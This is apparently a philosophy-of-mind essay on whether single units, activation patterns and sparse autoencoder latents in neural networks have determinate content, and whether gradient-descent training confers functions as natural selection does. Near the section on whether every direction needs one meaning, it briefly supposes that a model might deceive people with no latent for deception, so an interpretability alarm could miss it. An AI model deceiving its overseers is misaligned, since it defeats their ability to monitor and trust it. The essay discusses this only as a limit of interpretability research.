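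Among those who deny that single units have content, only Duede makes a claim that we can test in this way. If a code is fully distributed, changing any unit should affect the network's response to everything. The circuit does not behave this way, and the French unit suggests that at least some units in real networks don't either. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing one unit's activation in GPT-2 XL changed the answer as expected, so many units may have no separate effect worth labelling. Cao, Egan, and Hutto and Myin can accept any result, because they dispute only whether what *h* does makes it represent something.

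An engineer fixing the circuit's error on the photograph of a dog beside a car would do so differently under the disjunctive answer and the answer that gives *h* one content per output. If *h* represents "cat or car", it was right about the photograph, and she should change how the circuit combines its units, for example by requiring the fur to be in the same place as whatever set *h* to 1. If *h* represents a cat for the cat output, it was wrong, and she should replace it with separate units for cats and cars. Either repair would work, so she could not tell from its success which content *h* had.

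## Do patterns across units have the determinate content that single units lack?

In the invented circuit, *h* and *f* together distinguish cats from cars and dogs, which neither unit can do alone. So perhaps content belongs to the pattern of activation across several units. People have defended three kinds of pattern: clusters of similar activations, directions, and regions with sharp boundaries. All three are easiest to picture in activation space, where a layer's response to an input is a point.

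### Clusters of activations

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, criticises the common practice of giving each unit its own content and treating a pattern's content as the sum of its units' contents. This practice leads to long disjunctions and obscures what two networks have in common when they perform the same task equally well with quite different weights. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (Shea, 2007), he again argues that we should say explicitly which items in such a network carry content.

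Shea's own proposal starts from the whole layer. When a trained network classifies its training examples, the points for the examples it gets right often form clusters in activation space, and he takes these clusters as the vehicles of representation. One of his examples is NETtalk, a 1987 network that converts written English into speech sounds. Each output unit stands for one sound, but the points in the layer before them fell into two broad groups, one for vowels and one for consonants.

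Shea attributes content to clusters because they help explain how a network handles new inputs. If the point for a new input falls in an existing cluster, later layers treat it much like the training examples there. If the network keeps giving right answers for such inputs, the inputs presumably share some property with those training examples. The cluster represents the property that its training examples share, that distinguishes them from the examples in other clusters, and that is relevant to what the outputs represent. If an input falls in the cluster but lacks the property, the network misrepresents it.

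On this account, the invented circuit makes an error that would not count as one under the disjunctive answer. The photographs of a cat on a car and a dog beside a car both have the values (1, 1, 1) for *h*, *f* and *m*. Shea defines clusters using only examples that the network classifies correctly, so (1, 1, 1) represents a cat together with a car, and the circuit misrepresents the photograph of the dog.

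But clusters do not make content determinate by themselves. Shea imagines a cluster whose examples are all red, and therefore also all have the property "red or blue or green or yellow". He excludes such disjunctions by allowing only properties that could appear in laws of nature, and he leaves it to other philosophers to explain which properties those are.

The frog's problem also arises whenever two ordinary properties occur together in training. Shea retells an unpublished story about a network that learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks and then failed on a new batch. The photographers had taken all the tank pictures in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, so "tank" and "morning light" fitted the original photographs equally well. The network had learned to respond to the light.

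Finally, Shea derives the content of clusters from the content of the outputs. In a network trained on labelled examples, the outputs get their content from the intentions of the people who trained it. If it is unclear whether an output represents cats or images labelled "cat", the content of the clusters will be unclear in the same way.

### Directions, and whether interference is an error

Clusters are an inefficient way to describe combinations. The five-feature network would need ten clusters, one for each feature and one for each neighbouring pair that it reads correctly. Five directions cover the same cases because the effects of the features add together.

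When features 2 and 5 occur together, this network misses both and has a positive readout for feature 1, which is absent. All three features raise the first unit, so if that unit represents "feature 1, 2 or 5", it is correct. If the direction for feature 1 represents feature 1, we can locate the mistake in that direction, which is active although feature 1 is absent.

However, the direction for feature 1 lies exactly along the axis of the first unit, so these two verdicts are about the same number. They separate if we again rotate the pentagon by 18 degrees:

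| When features 2 and 5 are present | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Features that raise the first unit | 1, 2 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| Activation of the first unit | 0.618 | 0.588 |
| Measurement along the direction for feature 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Readout for feature 1 | 0.309 | 0.309 |

The rotation changes the unit's disjunctive content from "feature 1, 2 or 5" to "feature 1 or 5", although the network behaves exactly as before. The content assigned to the direction stays the same. This is a good reason to prefer directions to single units as vehicles of content, at least in layers where nothing favours the units' axes.

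We should count this interference as misrepresentation, even though we could avoid attributing an error by giving the direction the disjunctive content "feature 1, or features 2 and 5 together". We know that the readout is for tracking feature 1, because during training the program compared it with the true value of feature 1 on every input. Responding to features 2 and 5 together made the training error larger, and the response persists only because the network stores five features in two units. We left foxes out of the content of *h* for the same reason.

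The activations alone would not support this verdict, which also depends on the readout's purpose. The layer has the same activations when only feature 1 is present, at a strength of 0.618, as when only features 2 and 5 are present, both at full strength. No cluster, direction or region in this layer could therefore distinguish the two cases. This confusion is uncommon, however. If each feature is either absent or fully present, and is present in 5 per cent of inputs, features 2 and 5 together produce about one in twenty of the cases where only the readout for feature 1 is positive.

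When feature 2 occurs alone, it has a small effect on the readout for feature 1. If that effect stays below the threshold, nothing later in the network receives it, so it would be odd to call it a misrepresentation. The vehicle of representation therefore has to be the region of activation space where the readout along feature 1's direction exceeds the threshold, rather than the direction alone.

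### Regions between thresholds

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, propose polytopes, which are flat-sided regions of activation space, as the basic items. Each later unit with a cut-off at zero divides the space into a part where the unit is on and a part where it is off. Together, these boundaries cut the space into polytopes. The same later units are on at every point within a polytope, so the rest of the network applies a single fixed linear calculation there.

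In the five-feature network, the thresholds of the five readouts cut the plane into 16 regions. Every readout is zero in a pentagon at the centre. Five triangles surround the pentagon, each with only one positive readout, and ten open regions lie beyond them, each with two or three. The point for features 2 and 5 lies inside the triangle for feature 1, so a theory that uses polytopes as vehicles has to explain the same error.

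Black and colleagues turned to polytopes partly because the meaning of a direction can change with the strength of the activation. When they scaled up the activations that a picture of a cougar produced in one layer, the network classified the picture as a cheetah, although the direction of the activations had not changed. They then grouped nearby activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 with a clustering algorithm and found that most groups had a single theme, such as one type of animal or strings of DNA. When they grouped inputs only by which later units were on or off, they also got groups with a clear theme.

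They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between pictures of different categories than between pictures of the same category. This was true in a trained network, where the difference was small but statistically clear, and larger in layers nearer the output. They also expected the classification to change where the scaled activations crossed many boundaries, but it often changed where there were few.

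The results do not clearly favour regions over directions, because most of the directions that Black and colleagues found by a standard method also seemed to have one meaning. Finding a single theme in a region is also weak evidence that the region has one meaning, since the inputs in any small enough region will resemble one another. In the extreme case, each region would contain one input, and the resulting catalogue could not be applied to new inputs, so it could never be wrong. The number of polytopes also grows exponentially with the number of units, and Black and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of using them outweigh the drawbacks.

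### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

In a real network, researchers usually look for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of one layer. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its general form. Let *x* be the list of activations that an input produces in the layer. The autoencoder calculates

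*a* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Da* + *c*

where *E* and *D* are tables of weights and *b* and *c* are lists of constants. The list *a* has one number for each latent, and usually many more entries than *x*. Each latent has its own row of *E*, which determines when it is active, and its own column of *D*, which is the direction it contributes. So *x̂* is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the activation of its latent. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

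‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*a*)

The first term is the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using many latents, in the simplest version the sum of their activations, and *λ* sets its weight. With this penalty, the directions must have a fixed length, or the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Other versions allow only a fixed number of latents to be active.

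This objective has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that a few features explain any given input, so that rebuilding the activations from those features' directions best satisfies the objective. They then label the latents from the inputs that activate them, much as they label units, and with many of the same risks.

### Are latents cleaner than units?

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared units and latents using two language models and five collections of labelled text. For each label, such as "noun" or "verb", they picked the 80 units or latents with the highest average activation and measured how much the lists for different labels overlapped. For parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was about 38 per cent for the original units and 18 per cent for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents. Larger autoencoders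 had less overlap.

Their second measure asks how well the size of a unit's activation separates the labels. For *k* labels, it uses the distribution of the unit's activation under each label and the average *M* of these distributions:

score = √( [*H*(*M*) − average *H* under each label] / log₂ *k* )

*H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the unit has the same distribution under every label and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. These are the averages for Gemma-2-2B:

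| Labels | Original units | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of name (7) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The improvement is consistent, but this score does not measure whether a latent responds to only one feature. Suppose a unit's activation is always near 1 for world news, 2 for sport, 3 for business and 4 for science. The unit responds to all four topics but would still get a perfect score of 1. Latents' scores are also raised by a rule that gives a perfect score to any unit that is active for only one label.

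Interventions provide stronger evidence. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept from a model while leaving the others intact. One method, which reduces activations more strongly when their values are more typical of the target concept, worked better on latents than on units in 38 of 40 comparisons. A second method of partial suppression worked better on latents in all 40. But setting the relevant latents to zero worked better than zeroing units in only 19. If each latent corresponded to one concept, zeroing it should have removed that concept and left the others intact.

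The evidence from image models is also mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a unit by how similar the images that activate it are, giving more weight to stronger activations. In the layers tested, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best latent from one type of autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the number of latents. When 71 participants were asked which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, their answers agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. However, the high scores are for the best latents, and the method relies on another network to measure similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither a second network nor labelled concepts.

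Many latents are less pure than the best ones. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, describe a latent whose strongest activations were all for polar bears and ice, while weaker ones included sports and food. They added a term to the training objective that rewards latents for responding to similar images. For one combination of image model and autoencoder, this raised the share of a latent's activating images that belonged to its most common category from 0.152 under the usual objective to 0.723. The purity of a set of latents therefore depends partly on what researchers reward in training.

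*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, a 2025 conference paper on language models, likewise finds that ordinary autoencoders isolate features incompletely. Its Feature Monosemanticity Score measures how the ability to classify a concept changes when researchers add or remove latents. The paper's method trains the autoencoder with labelled concepts, which improved detection of toxic text, writing style and private information. But an autoencoder that learns from a researcher's labels is weaker evidence that the network itself separates those concepts.

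### Different latents for the same layer

Leask and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders do not find a canonical set of latents, which would be unique, complete and atomic (its members would not divide into smaller ones). If latents were the natural vehicles of content, we might expect every good autoencoder to find the same ones.

One sign is that a single latent can split into several in a larger autoencoder. In an earlier study, a small autoencoder had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three, including one for the letters and another for the digits. Larger autoencoders also capture information that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of the smallest GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger sets to smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction,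 which means the smaller set was incomplete. Others made it worse because they repeated what the smaller set already contained.

Larger sets also contain latents that combine features instead of dividing them. Suppose a layer stores three colours and three shapes in six perpendicular directions of length 1. With six latents, a blue square needs two of them, each with an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2. With nine latents, one for each combination, a blue square needs only one. That latent's direction lies halfway between "blue" and "square", and an activation of √2 rebuilds the same point exactly, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "blue square" latent even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

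Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents. It broke a latent for Einstein into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. These component latents resembled the latents of smaller autoencoders.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a stranger effect of the same penalty. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, one latent responded to words that begin with S fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 means all such words and no others. But it did not respond to "short". A more specific latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the direction for "starts with S". This component was only about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the latent for "short" was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same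 amount of that direction.

To test whether this component mattered, Chanin and colleagues set the latent for "short" to zero and measured how much worse the model became at naming the first letter. Zeroing this latent had a much larger effect than zeroing any other, and the effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component. They call the phenomenon absorption and found it in every autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds that other researchers had released.

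In a toy version, an autoencoder with four latents recovered four perpendicular features perfectly when they occurred independently. When the second feature was made to occur only with the first, the first latent stopped responding whenever the second feature was present. As with the blue square, activating one latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two.

Even two autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. Suppose a layer stores six equally common features in perpendicular directions and an autoencoder has only five latents. If it uses one latent for each of five features and drops the sixth, the loss is the same whichever feature it drops, so the choice depends on the random starting weights.

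### Indeterminate content or an imperfect tool?

Absorption looks like a fault in the autoencoder. Gemma-2-2B can still name the first letter of "short", and a simple probe finds the "starts with S" direction in its activations. The model has this information and uses it, but the autoencoder attributes it to a different latent. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the network represents "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". It would also be a mistake to conclude that the network lacks a feature because an autoencoder ran out of latents and dropped it.

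Splitting and combination are harder to attribute to the autoencoder alone. An autoencoder is trained only on one layer's activations, without regard to how later layers use them. If content depends partly on that use, disagreement between two autoencoders does not settle whether the network itself favours one description. Researchers could examine the later units. If one of them responds to blue squares but not to other blue things or other squares, "blue square" describes something the network uses. If the later units respond to colour and shape separately, the latent for blue squares only reflects the sparsity penalty.

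In some cases, the later layers may not determine the latent's content either. If they only add up weighted contributions, the direction for Einstein has exactly the same effect as the directions for scientists, Germany and famous people combined in the right proportions. Both descriptions would predict the same behaviour, even under intervention. Alternatively, some later units may use the "scientist" part alone while others respond only to the whole, which would give the latent different contents for different consumers, as with *h*. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether a canonical set exists. They recommend choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task, which makes sense for an engineer whether the content is indeterminate or merely hard to find.

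### Does every direction need a single meaning?

Much of this research assumes that each direction, once separated from the others, will have one meaning that a person can recognise. Neither superposition nor the use of directions implies this. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which has a precise role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had a direction for such a counter, the texts that activated it might look unrelated, and a researcher might call it polysemantic even if its content were determinate.

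It is also unclear what counts as one meaning. "Dog" and "greyhound" each seem to be a single concept, though "dog" covers many breeds. We could describe a network's single direction for dogs as monosemantic or as a merger of dozens of features. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that even a well-defined part of a network may draw distinctions that do not match human categories. In the three models it examines, combinations of such parts matched human concepts considerably better than the best single part did.

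The role of a direction may also vary with context. In one kind of sentence, the network might use a latent to determine whether the subject is plural, while the latent's strongest activations across a large collection of text suggest a narrower role. A label based on those activations would miss how the network uses the latent in that kind of sentence.

Some of a model's abilities may not correspond to any distinct internal state. A chess program that searches through thousands of continuations may choose the stronger of two moves without any internal state that represents why it is stronger, because the reasons are spread over the whole search. Similarly, a model might deceive people even though a complete list of its latents contains none for deception, so an engineer who wants an alarm for deception could not count on finding a latent for it. Some directions may still have determinate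 content, but researchers have to establish this for each one.

### What would make a latent monosemantic?

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that researchers disagree partly because they use the word in five ways. They call a unit or latent monosemantic if:

- it responds to a coherent set of inputs
- it reliably detects a particular concept
- it has a short description in ordinary language
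- it plays a single causal role in the model's computation
- it cannot be split into smaller components.

The paper argues that some criteria used for monosemanticity provide only inconclusive evidence of it, while others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. It holds that just two criteria define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that makes a causal difference in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measures how much a description improves predictions of a latent's activation on new examples, and similarly warns that an improvement does not prove that the latent is monosemantic.

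By the two constitutive criteria, *h* in the invented circuit is arguably monosemantic, with the content "cat or car", even though cats and cars are hardly a coherent set. It is a single variable in the circuit's equations. Splitting it into a cat variable and a car variable would not improve the explanation at that level, because *h* affects the outputs in the same way whether a cat or a car set it to 1. The first unit of the rotated five-feature network fails the criteria, because its behaviour is easier to understand in terms of the five directions. For the Einstein latent, the answer depends on whether we want to explain how the model handles famous people in general or this one physicist.

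The phrase "at the chosen level of detail" means that part of the answer depends on the researcher. Once she has chosen a level, whether splitting a latent improves the explanation is a factual question. But a theory of content that aims to be independent of anyone's interests would also have to specify which level is right.

A latent could satisfy both criteria and still have indeterminate content, as in the frog case. Suppose a single latent played the same role as the full-stop unit, and splitting it would explain nothing further. It could still represent either that a sentence has ended or that a capital letter comes next.

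## How does training differ from evolution as a history that could fix content?

Teleosemantic theories use a history of selection to explain what the frog's state represents. A network has no ancestors, but its training history explains why its weights have their present values. This history can help fix content in the same way only if training gives functions to parts of the network.

### Functions without reproduction

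Unlike the things natural selection works on, weights do not reproduce. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that functions do not require reproduction. On his theory, a thing's function is whatever it did that helped it reproduce, or merely survive, better than others in its population.

Garson starts from three reasons for explaining functions by selection. Selection distinguishes functions from accidents, such as the heart's thumping noise, makes sense of malfunction, and explains why a thing exists. For example, if some biologists are right, zebras have stripes because stripes deterred biting flies. None of these reasons depends on reproduction, so Garson concludes that other kinds of selection should confer functions too.

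Garson's main example is competition between synapses, the connections between neurons. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel covered one eye of newborn kittens for several months. Most neurons in a kitten's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes, but in these kittens most responded only to the open eye. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because kittens with both eyes covered kept neurons that responded to both. The connections from the open eye must have driven out the others. Garson says the surviving synapses gained a new function through this competition, carrying visual information to the rest of the brain.

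A trait does not gain a function just because things that have it survive longer. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson argues that this is because the rocks are not a population, since the survival of one makes no difference to the others. Neander objected that rocks in a pile do grind each other down. Garson replies that in a real population most members affect most others. When several neurons compete for one muscle fibre, for example, one succeeds and all the rest fail. In a pyramid of ten rocks, only 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch. He admits that any exact threshold for how many members must affect each other would be somewhat arbitrary.

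Reinforcement alone does not give a synapse a function either. Under Hebb's rule, a synapse grows stronger when the neurons it connects are active together. Garson points out in an earlier paper, *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (2012), that nearly every synapse that depends on activity reinforces itself in some such way. If that were enough to confer a function, almost all of these synapses would have one. He therefore requires that a synapse be reinforced over some other synapse because of what it does.

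### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeats one step:

*w* → *w* − *η*∇*L*

Here *w* is the list of all the weights and *L* is the error, usually on a small random batch of examples. The gradient ∇*L* lists how fast the error would rise if each weight increased, and *η* is the learning rate. For a single weight between two units, one example contributes a change of

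Δ*w* = *η* × *a* × *d*

where *a* is the activation of the first unit and *d* is how fast the error would fall if the second unit's sum increased. Hebb's rule has the second unit's activation in place of *d*, so it strengthens a connection whether or not this helps. Gradient descent strengthens a connection only if that would reduce the error on the example.

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. Gradient descent has something like inheritance, because each set of weights is a slightly altered version of the last. But it has no reproduction, and no variants in the usual sense. The training program calculates which nearby weights would do better without building the alternatives, and then overwrites the old weights.

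Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that a single system can adapt without reproducing. Its features must vary, some of its states must last longer than others, and each state must last about as long as the states shortly before it. He illustrates this with a combination lock with 23 letter wheels. Someone who tried one random combination per second would need about 10²⁵ years to find the right phrase. If correct letters stayed in place, it would take about ten minutes, even if the letters had to be found in order.

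Arthur says gradient descent meets these conditions. The weights change, they change less as the error approaches its minimum, and small steps preserve most of what training has achieved. The changes are not purely random, but he compares them to those in selective breeding, where breeders also influence which variants appear. He includes the example mainly to stimulate ideas.

However, a weight can persist without being useful. Jermyn and colleagues started some toy networks with biases of about −1. No unit was active in these networks, so the weights had no gradient and would have stayed the same indefinitely. Arthur defines an adaptation as a value that makes a state last longer, so these starting biases would count as adaptations, even though the network could do nothing with them. To apply a theory of functions, we need to know whether a weight persists because it does something useful.

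A more exact comparison comes from a simple model of evolution. Suppose that a parent with genotype *x* leaves one exact copy and one mutant, *x* + *m*, and only one of them survives. Mutations are very small and equally likely in every direction. The mutant survives with probability ½ + *k*[*f*(*x* + *m*) − *f*(*x*)], where *f* is fitness and *k* is a constant. For a small mutation, the difference in fitness is approximately *m*·∇*f*, so the average change per generation is

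E[*m*(½ + *k* *m*·∇*f*)] = *kσ*²∇*f*

where *σ*² is the variance of the mutations in each direction. The term with ½ disappears because opposite mutations cancel. If fitness is the negative of the error, this is the same average step as in gradient descent with a learning rate of *kσ*².

The result requires that fitness stay the same as the population changes, that the genotype be a list of continuous numbers, and that each mutation spread or die out before the next one appears. A larger population that freely mixes its genes gives a similar result if mutations do not affect one another's fitness. Real evolution does not fully meet these conditions. The noise also differs, because two weights that depend on the same photographs tend to change together in training, whereas mutations in different directions are uncorrelated in this model.

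The philosopher Daniel Grimmer reaches a similar result for whole populations in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*. He follows the average genotype of a lineage that reproduces asexually. If the genotypes vary only a little, the average moves up the gradient of the logarithm of fitness by an amount proportional to their variance, so without variation it does not move. But Grimmer compares a single training run to a lifetime, and a series of runs, each with improved starting conditions, to a series of generations.

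These results do not settle whether training confers functions. Many search methods that use only nearby values and favour no direction in advance follow the gradient on average. The remaining question is whether selection requires competing variants that actually exist.

Garson retells a stock example in which a leaking hose in a laboratory knocks out every scientist who tries to repair it. The leak persists because it knocks them out, but that is not its function, because nothing selected the leak over an alternative. In gradient descent, by contrast, a weight would have changed if a slightly higher or lower value had reduced the error more. This comparison between values supports all three of Garson's reasons: it separates useful effects from accidents, explains why the weight has its value, and sets a standard that the network can later fail to meet. So gradient descent can reasonably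 be counted as selection, even though the program only calculates the alternatives.

### No rivals, and no random mutations

Someone who insists on actual rivals may still find some inside a single network, because several units may be able to remove the same error. Once one has done so, *d* falls to zero and strengthening the others no longer helps. If training also shrinks every weight, as it did in the toy networks of Lecomte and colleagues, the connections that lose this competition disappear. This closely resembles several neurons competing for one muscle fibre. However, Garson limits his theory of biological functions to biological populations, so applying it to networks goes beyond what he claims.

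Millikan's theory offers another way to assign functions without rivals. A colour pattern that no chameleon has had before still has the function of camouflage, which it derives from the skin mechanism that produced it. Likewise, engineers build training programs to reduce errors, so the resulting weights could derive that function from the program. But then every weight has the same function, which doesn't determine whether a particular unit should respond to cats. The function also ultimately depends on what the engineers wanted, which we might have hoped to leave out of a theory of the network's content.

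In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) say the crucial difference between training and natural selection is that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights to reduce error. They hold that this difference does not matter to teleosemantics, because both processes establish a goal and distinguish normal from abnormal ways of pursuing it.

Training changes weights in directions that reduce error, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help. This difference does not seem to prevent training from producing functions, because a function depends on why something survived. Garson likewise allows selection among synapses that did not arise at random. But a goal for the whole network does not give each unit a content. The difference in direction also affects which accidents we should expect. A useless mutation can spread through a population by chance,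 while the training examples do not change a weight that has no effect on the error, so it may keep its random starting value. Some of a unit's responses could therefore be left over from before training, and those responses would have no function.

### A known objective and a recorded dataset

Engineers can keep every example used to train a network, the formula for the error and the weights at each stage. They can then check whether a response to cars ever reduced the error, instead of inferring it from how the network behaves now. By contrast, nobody can list the flies that the frog's ancestors caught, and Garson notes that the evolutionary history of many features of the brain is largely unknown.

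With a complete record of training, we can also see what happened in the unusual cases that separate cats from cat-like textures and from images labelled "cat". If the training set includes hairless cats and furry cushions, we can check how each changed the unit's connection to the cat output. A photograph of a cat on a sofa, labelled "sofa", would weaken that connection whenever the unit responded to it, even though it shows a cat.

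The error depends on the label, so when the label is wrong about whether a picture shows a cat, training favours the label. One might conclude that the unit represents "image labelled 'cat'". Alternatively, one could say that the person who labelled the sofa photograph made a mistake, because the labels were supposed to identify what was in the pictures. But then the content is fixed partly by people's intentions and not by the record of errors alone.

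### Weights rather than units

Training changes weights, but the candidates for representing something are activations. Goldstein and Levinstein say that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the error. Garson's theory fits connections particularly well, because a synapse is a connection. To apply it to unit 55, we have to work out the unit's function from its many incoming and outgoing weights.

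Evolution has a similar complication, because offspring inherit genes rather than hearts. Biologists can still say what hearts are for because a heart makes a fairly distinct contribution to survival. A unit may not make such a distinct contribution to a network's performance. In a layer without a privileged basis, we could rotate the starting weights and adjust the next layer to match. Plain gradient descent would then follow a rotated path, and the network would behave the same at every step, but its individual units would respond to different combinations of features. The training history of such a layer therefore gives us no more reason than the finished network does to assign functions to units instead of directions.

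### Several stages, and several runs

Goldstein and Levinstein describe two kinds of training that a chatbot usually goes through. The first adjusts the model to predict the next token in existing text. The second, called fine-tuning, adjusts the model towards answers that people or other AI systems rate highly.

The full-stop unit shows how such stages could conflict. The first stage presumably strengthened the unit's effect on capital letters because capitals usually follow full stops. Suppose engineers then fine-tuned the model to write messages without capitals, but stopped before this effect had disappeared. The unit would still raise the scores of capitals, as the first stage selected it to do, even though this would be a failure by the standard of the second stage.

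Garson expects such conflicts in brains, where something may be faulty by evolutionary standards but work properly by the standards of neural selection. He suggests drug addiction as a possible example. One could count only the most recent selection, as some philosophers do with the penguin's flippers, but a short fine-tuning stage may leave most weights almost unchanged. Garson thinks a synapse can gain a new function without losing its old ones, so a unit might have functions from both stages.

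Brains also have two kinds of history, but they are arranged differently, with evolution shaping the brain an animal is born with and learning then changing it. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, imitated this with small networks. In each generation, they briefly trained copies of the networks by gradient descent and selected the networks whose copies performed best after training. The next generation inherited the weights the selected networks had before training, with random changes.

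On a task of matching items with their attributes, the evolved networks did no better than random ones before training. But after 4,000 generations, they needed only 148 passes of gradient descent to learn the task, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. So selection had favoured weights that helped a network learn. If an animal's innate wiring has this kind of function, it need not represent anything at birth. A network that starts from random weights has no wiring that was selected for this function.

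Midler and Pan Vazquez also trained two networks to balance a pole, one by gradient descent and the other by a genetic algorithm, which copies the most successful networks with random changes. Both networks scored perfectly over 50 trials. In 10,000 randomly chosen situations, they chose the same direction more often than chance but differed clearly in how strongly they moved left or right. Two histories can therefore lead to equal success in different ways, but the difference in method may not be the cause, because two runs of gradient descent may also differ.

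Researchers can repeat a training run with new starting weights or without any pictures of cars, but nobody can rerun evolution with such changes. If a similar unit still developed for cats in repeated runs without cars, its response to cats would evidently not depend on cars. But a function normally depends on what actually happened, so a unit that developed in only one run out of a hundred could still have a function in that run.

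Repeated training runs can also create a real population. If an engineer trains twenty networks and keeps the one with the fewest errors on new photographs, the engineer has selected it over nineteen actual competitors. But this selection is very coarse, because it favours everything in the chosen network together, including any units that did nothing to help.

### Dividing a weight among its training examples

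In an invented example, a unit responds to cats, cars and clocks, and sends its activation to a later unit that contributes to several outputs. The weight between them starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.01, and the network is trained on 150 photographs. Each photograph changes the weight by *η* × *a* × *d*.

| Photographs | Number | Unit's activation (*a*) | Fall in error per increase in the later unit's sum (*d*) | Change per photograph | Total change |
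|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 60 | 2 | 1 | +0.02 | +1.2 |
| Cars | 40 | 1 | 3 | +0.03 | +1.2 |
| Clocks, first half | 25 | 1 | 1 | +0.01 | +0.25 |
| Clocks, second half | 25 | 1 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.25 |

The weight grows to 2.4. Cats and cars each account for 1.2 of this growth, and clocks have no overall effect. Someone who looked only at activations would see that the unit responds most strongly to cats and equally to cars and clocks. They could not tell that training strengthened this connection equally because of cats and cars, but not because of clocks.

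On a theory like Garson's, this connection has two functions, one for cats and one for cars. Responding to clocks is an accident, like the noise a heart makes. That is a better reason to exclude clocks from the unit's content than the size of the unit's response to them, but it applies only to this connection. Clocks might have strengthened the unit's connection to a different later unit, and the weights leading into the unit have their own histories.

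The same arithmetic works in a real network. The program already uses each example's contribution, but it normally adds the contributions together before changing the weight. With a million weights and a million photographs, storing each contribution separately would require a trillion numbers for every pass through the data. It takes less storage to save the network at intervals and recalculate the contributions of selected photographs at those points, which gives an estimate of what happened in between.

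### How much credit does each example deserve?

A photograph's contribution depends on what the network has already learned. Suppose a weight starts at 0, its best value is 1, and each photograph moves it half of the remaining distance. If a cat comes first and a car second, the cat contributes 0.5 and the car 0.25. If the car comes first, these contributions are reversed. The weight ends at 0.75 either way, so two identical networks can have training records in which different photographs contributed the most.

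It would be strange if the order of two photographs determined what a unit represented. We could instead compare the final weight with what it would have been without one of them. Removing either photograph lowers the weight from 0.75 to 0.5, so each gets credit for 0.25. These shares add up to only 0.5, not 0.75, because each photograph would have raised the weight more without the other. There is no single correct way to divide the credit in such a case, though by both methods the cat and the car each made a difference.

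The totals also depend on which part of training they cover. Near the end of training, the weight in the main example may settle at 2.4. Some cat and car photographs then push it up slightly, and others push it down. If the network fits each kind of photograph about equally well, these contributions may cancel within each kind. The total over the last few passes would then be zero for cats and cars as well as for clocks.

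This is awkward for theories that count only recent selection, since a weight may still be useful after it has stopped changing. Weight decay lets us detect this continuing use. If each pass shrinks the weight by 1 per cent, a weight of 2.4 loses 0.024, and the updates from all the photographs must together add 0.024 to keep it there. We can then check which kinds of photograph are responsible. The connection survives, fairly literally, because of what it does. Without decay, researchers could lower the weight by hand and see which photographs raise it again in training.

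### Does a fuller record make the content more determinate?

A record of contributions can help with the cat-and-car problem of deciding on which kinds of occasion a response is correct. In the invented example, the record gives us a reason to exclude clocks, but it gives us equally good reasons to include cats and to include cars. Garson's theory allows a trait to have several functions, so it does not require us to choose between them. The record therefore counts against treating the responses to cars as errors, and it does not lead to a single simple content such as "cat".

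The training record might help us choose between a disjunctive content and a separate content for each output. If cats had strengthened one outgoing connection and cars another, the unit would have a different history of use for each connection. In the example, both strengthened the same connection, so the record fits "cat or car" better. It does not show that combining cats and cars in one unit was useful, since the sharing may have been an accident of the starting weights.

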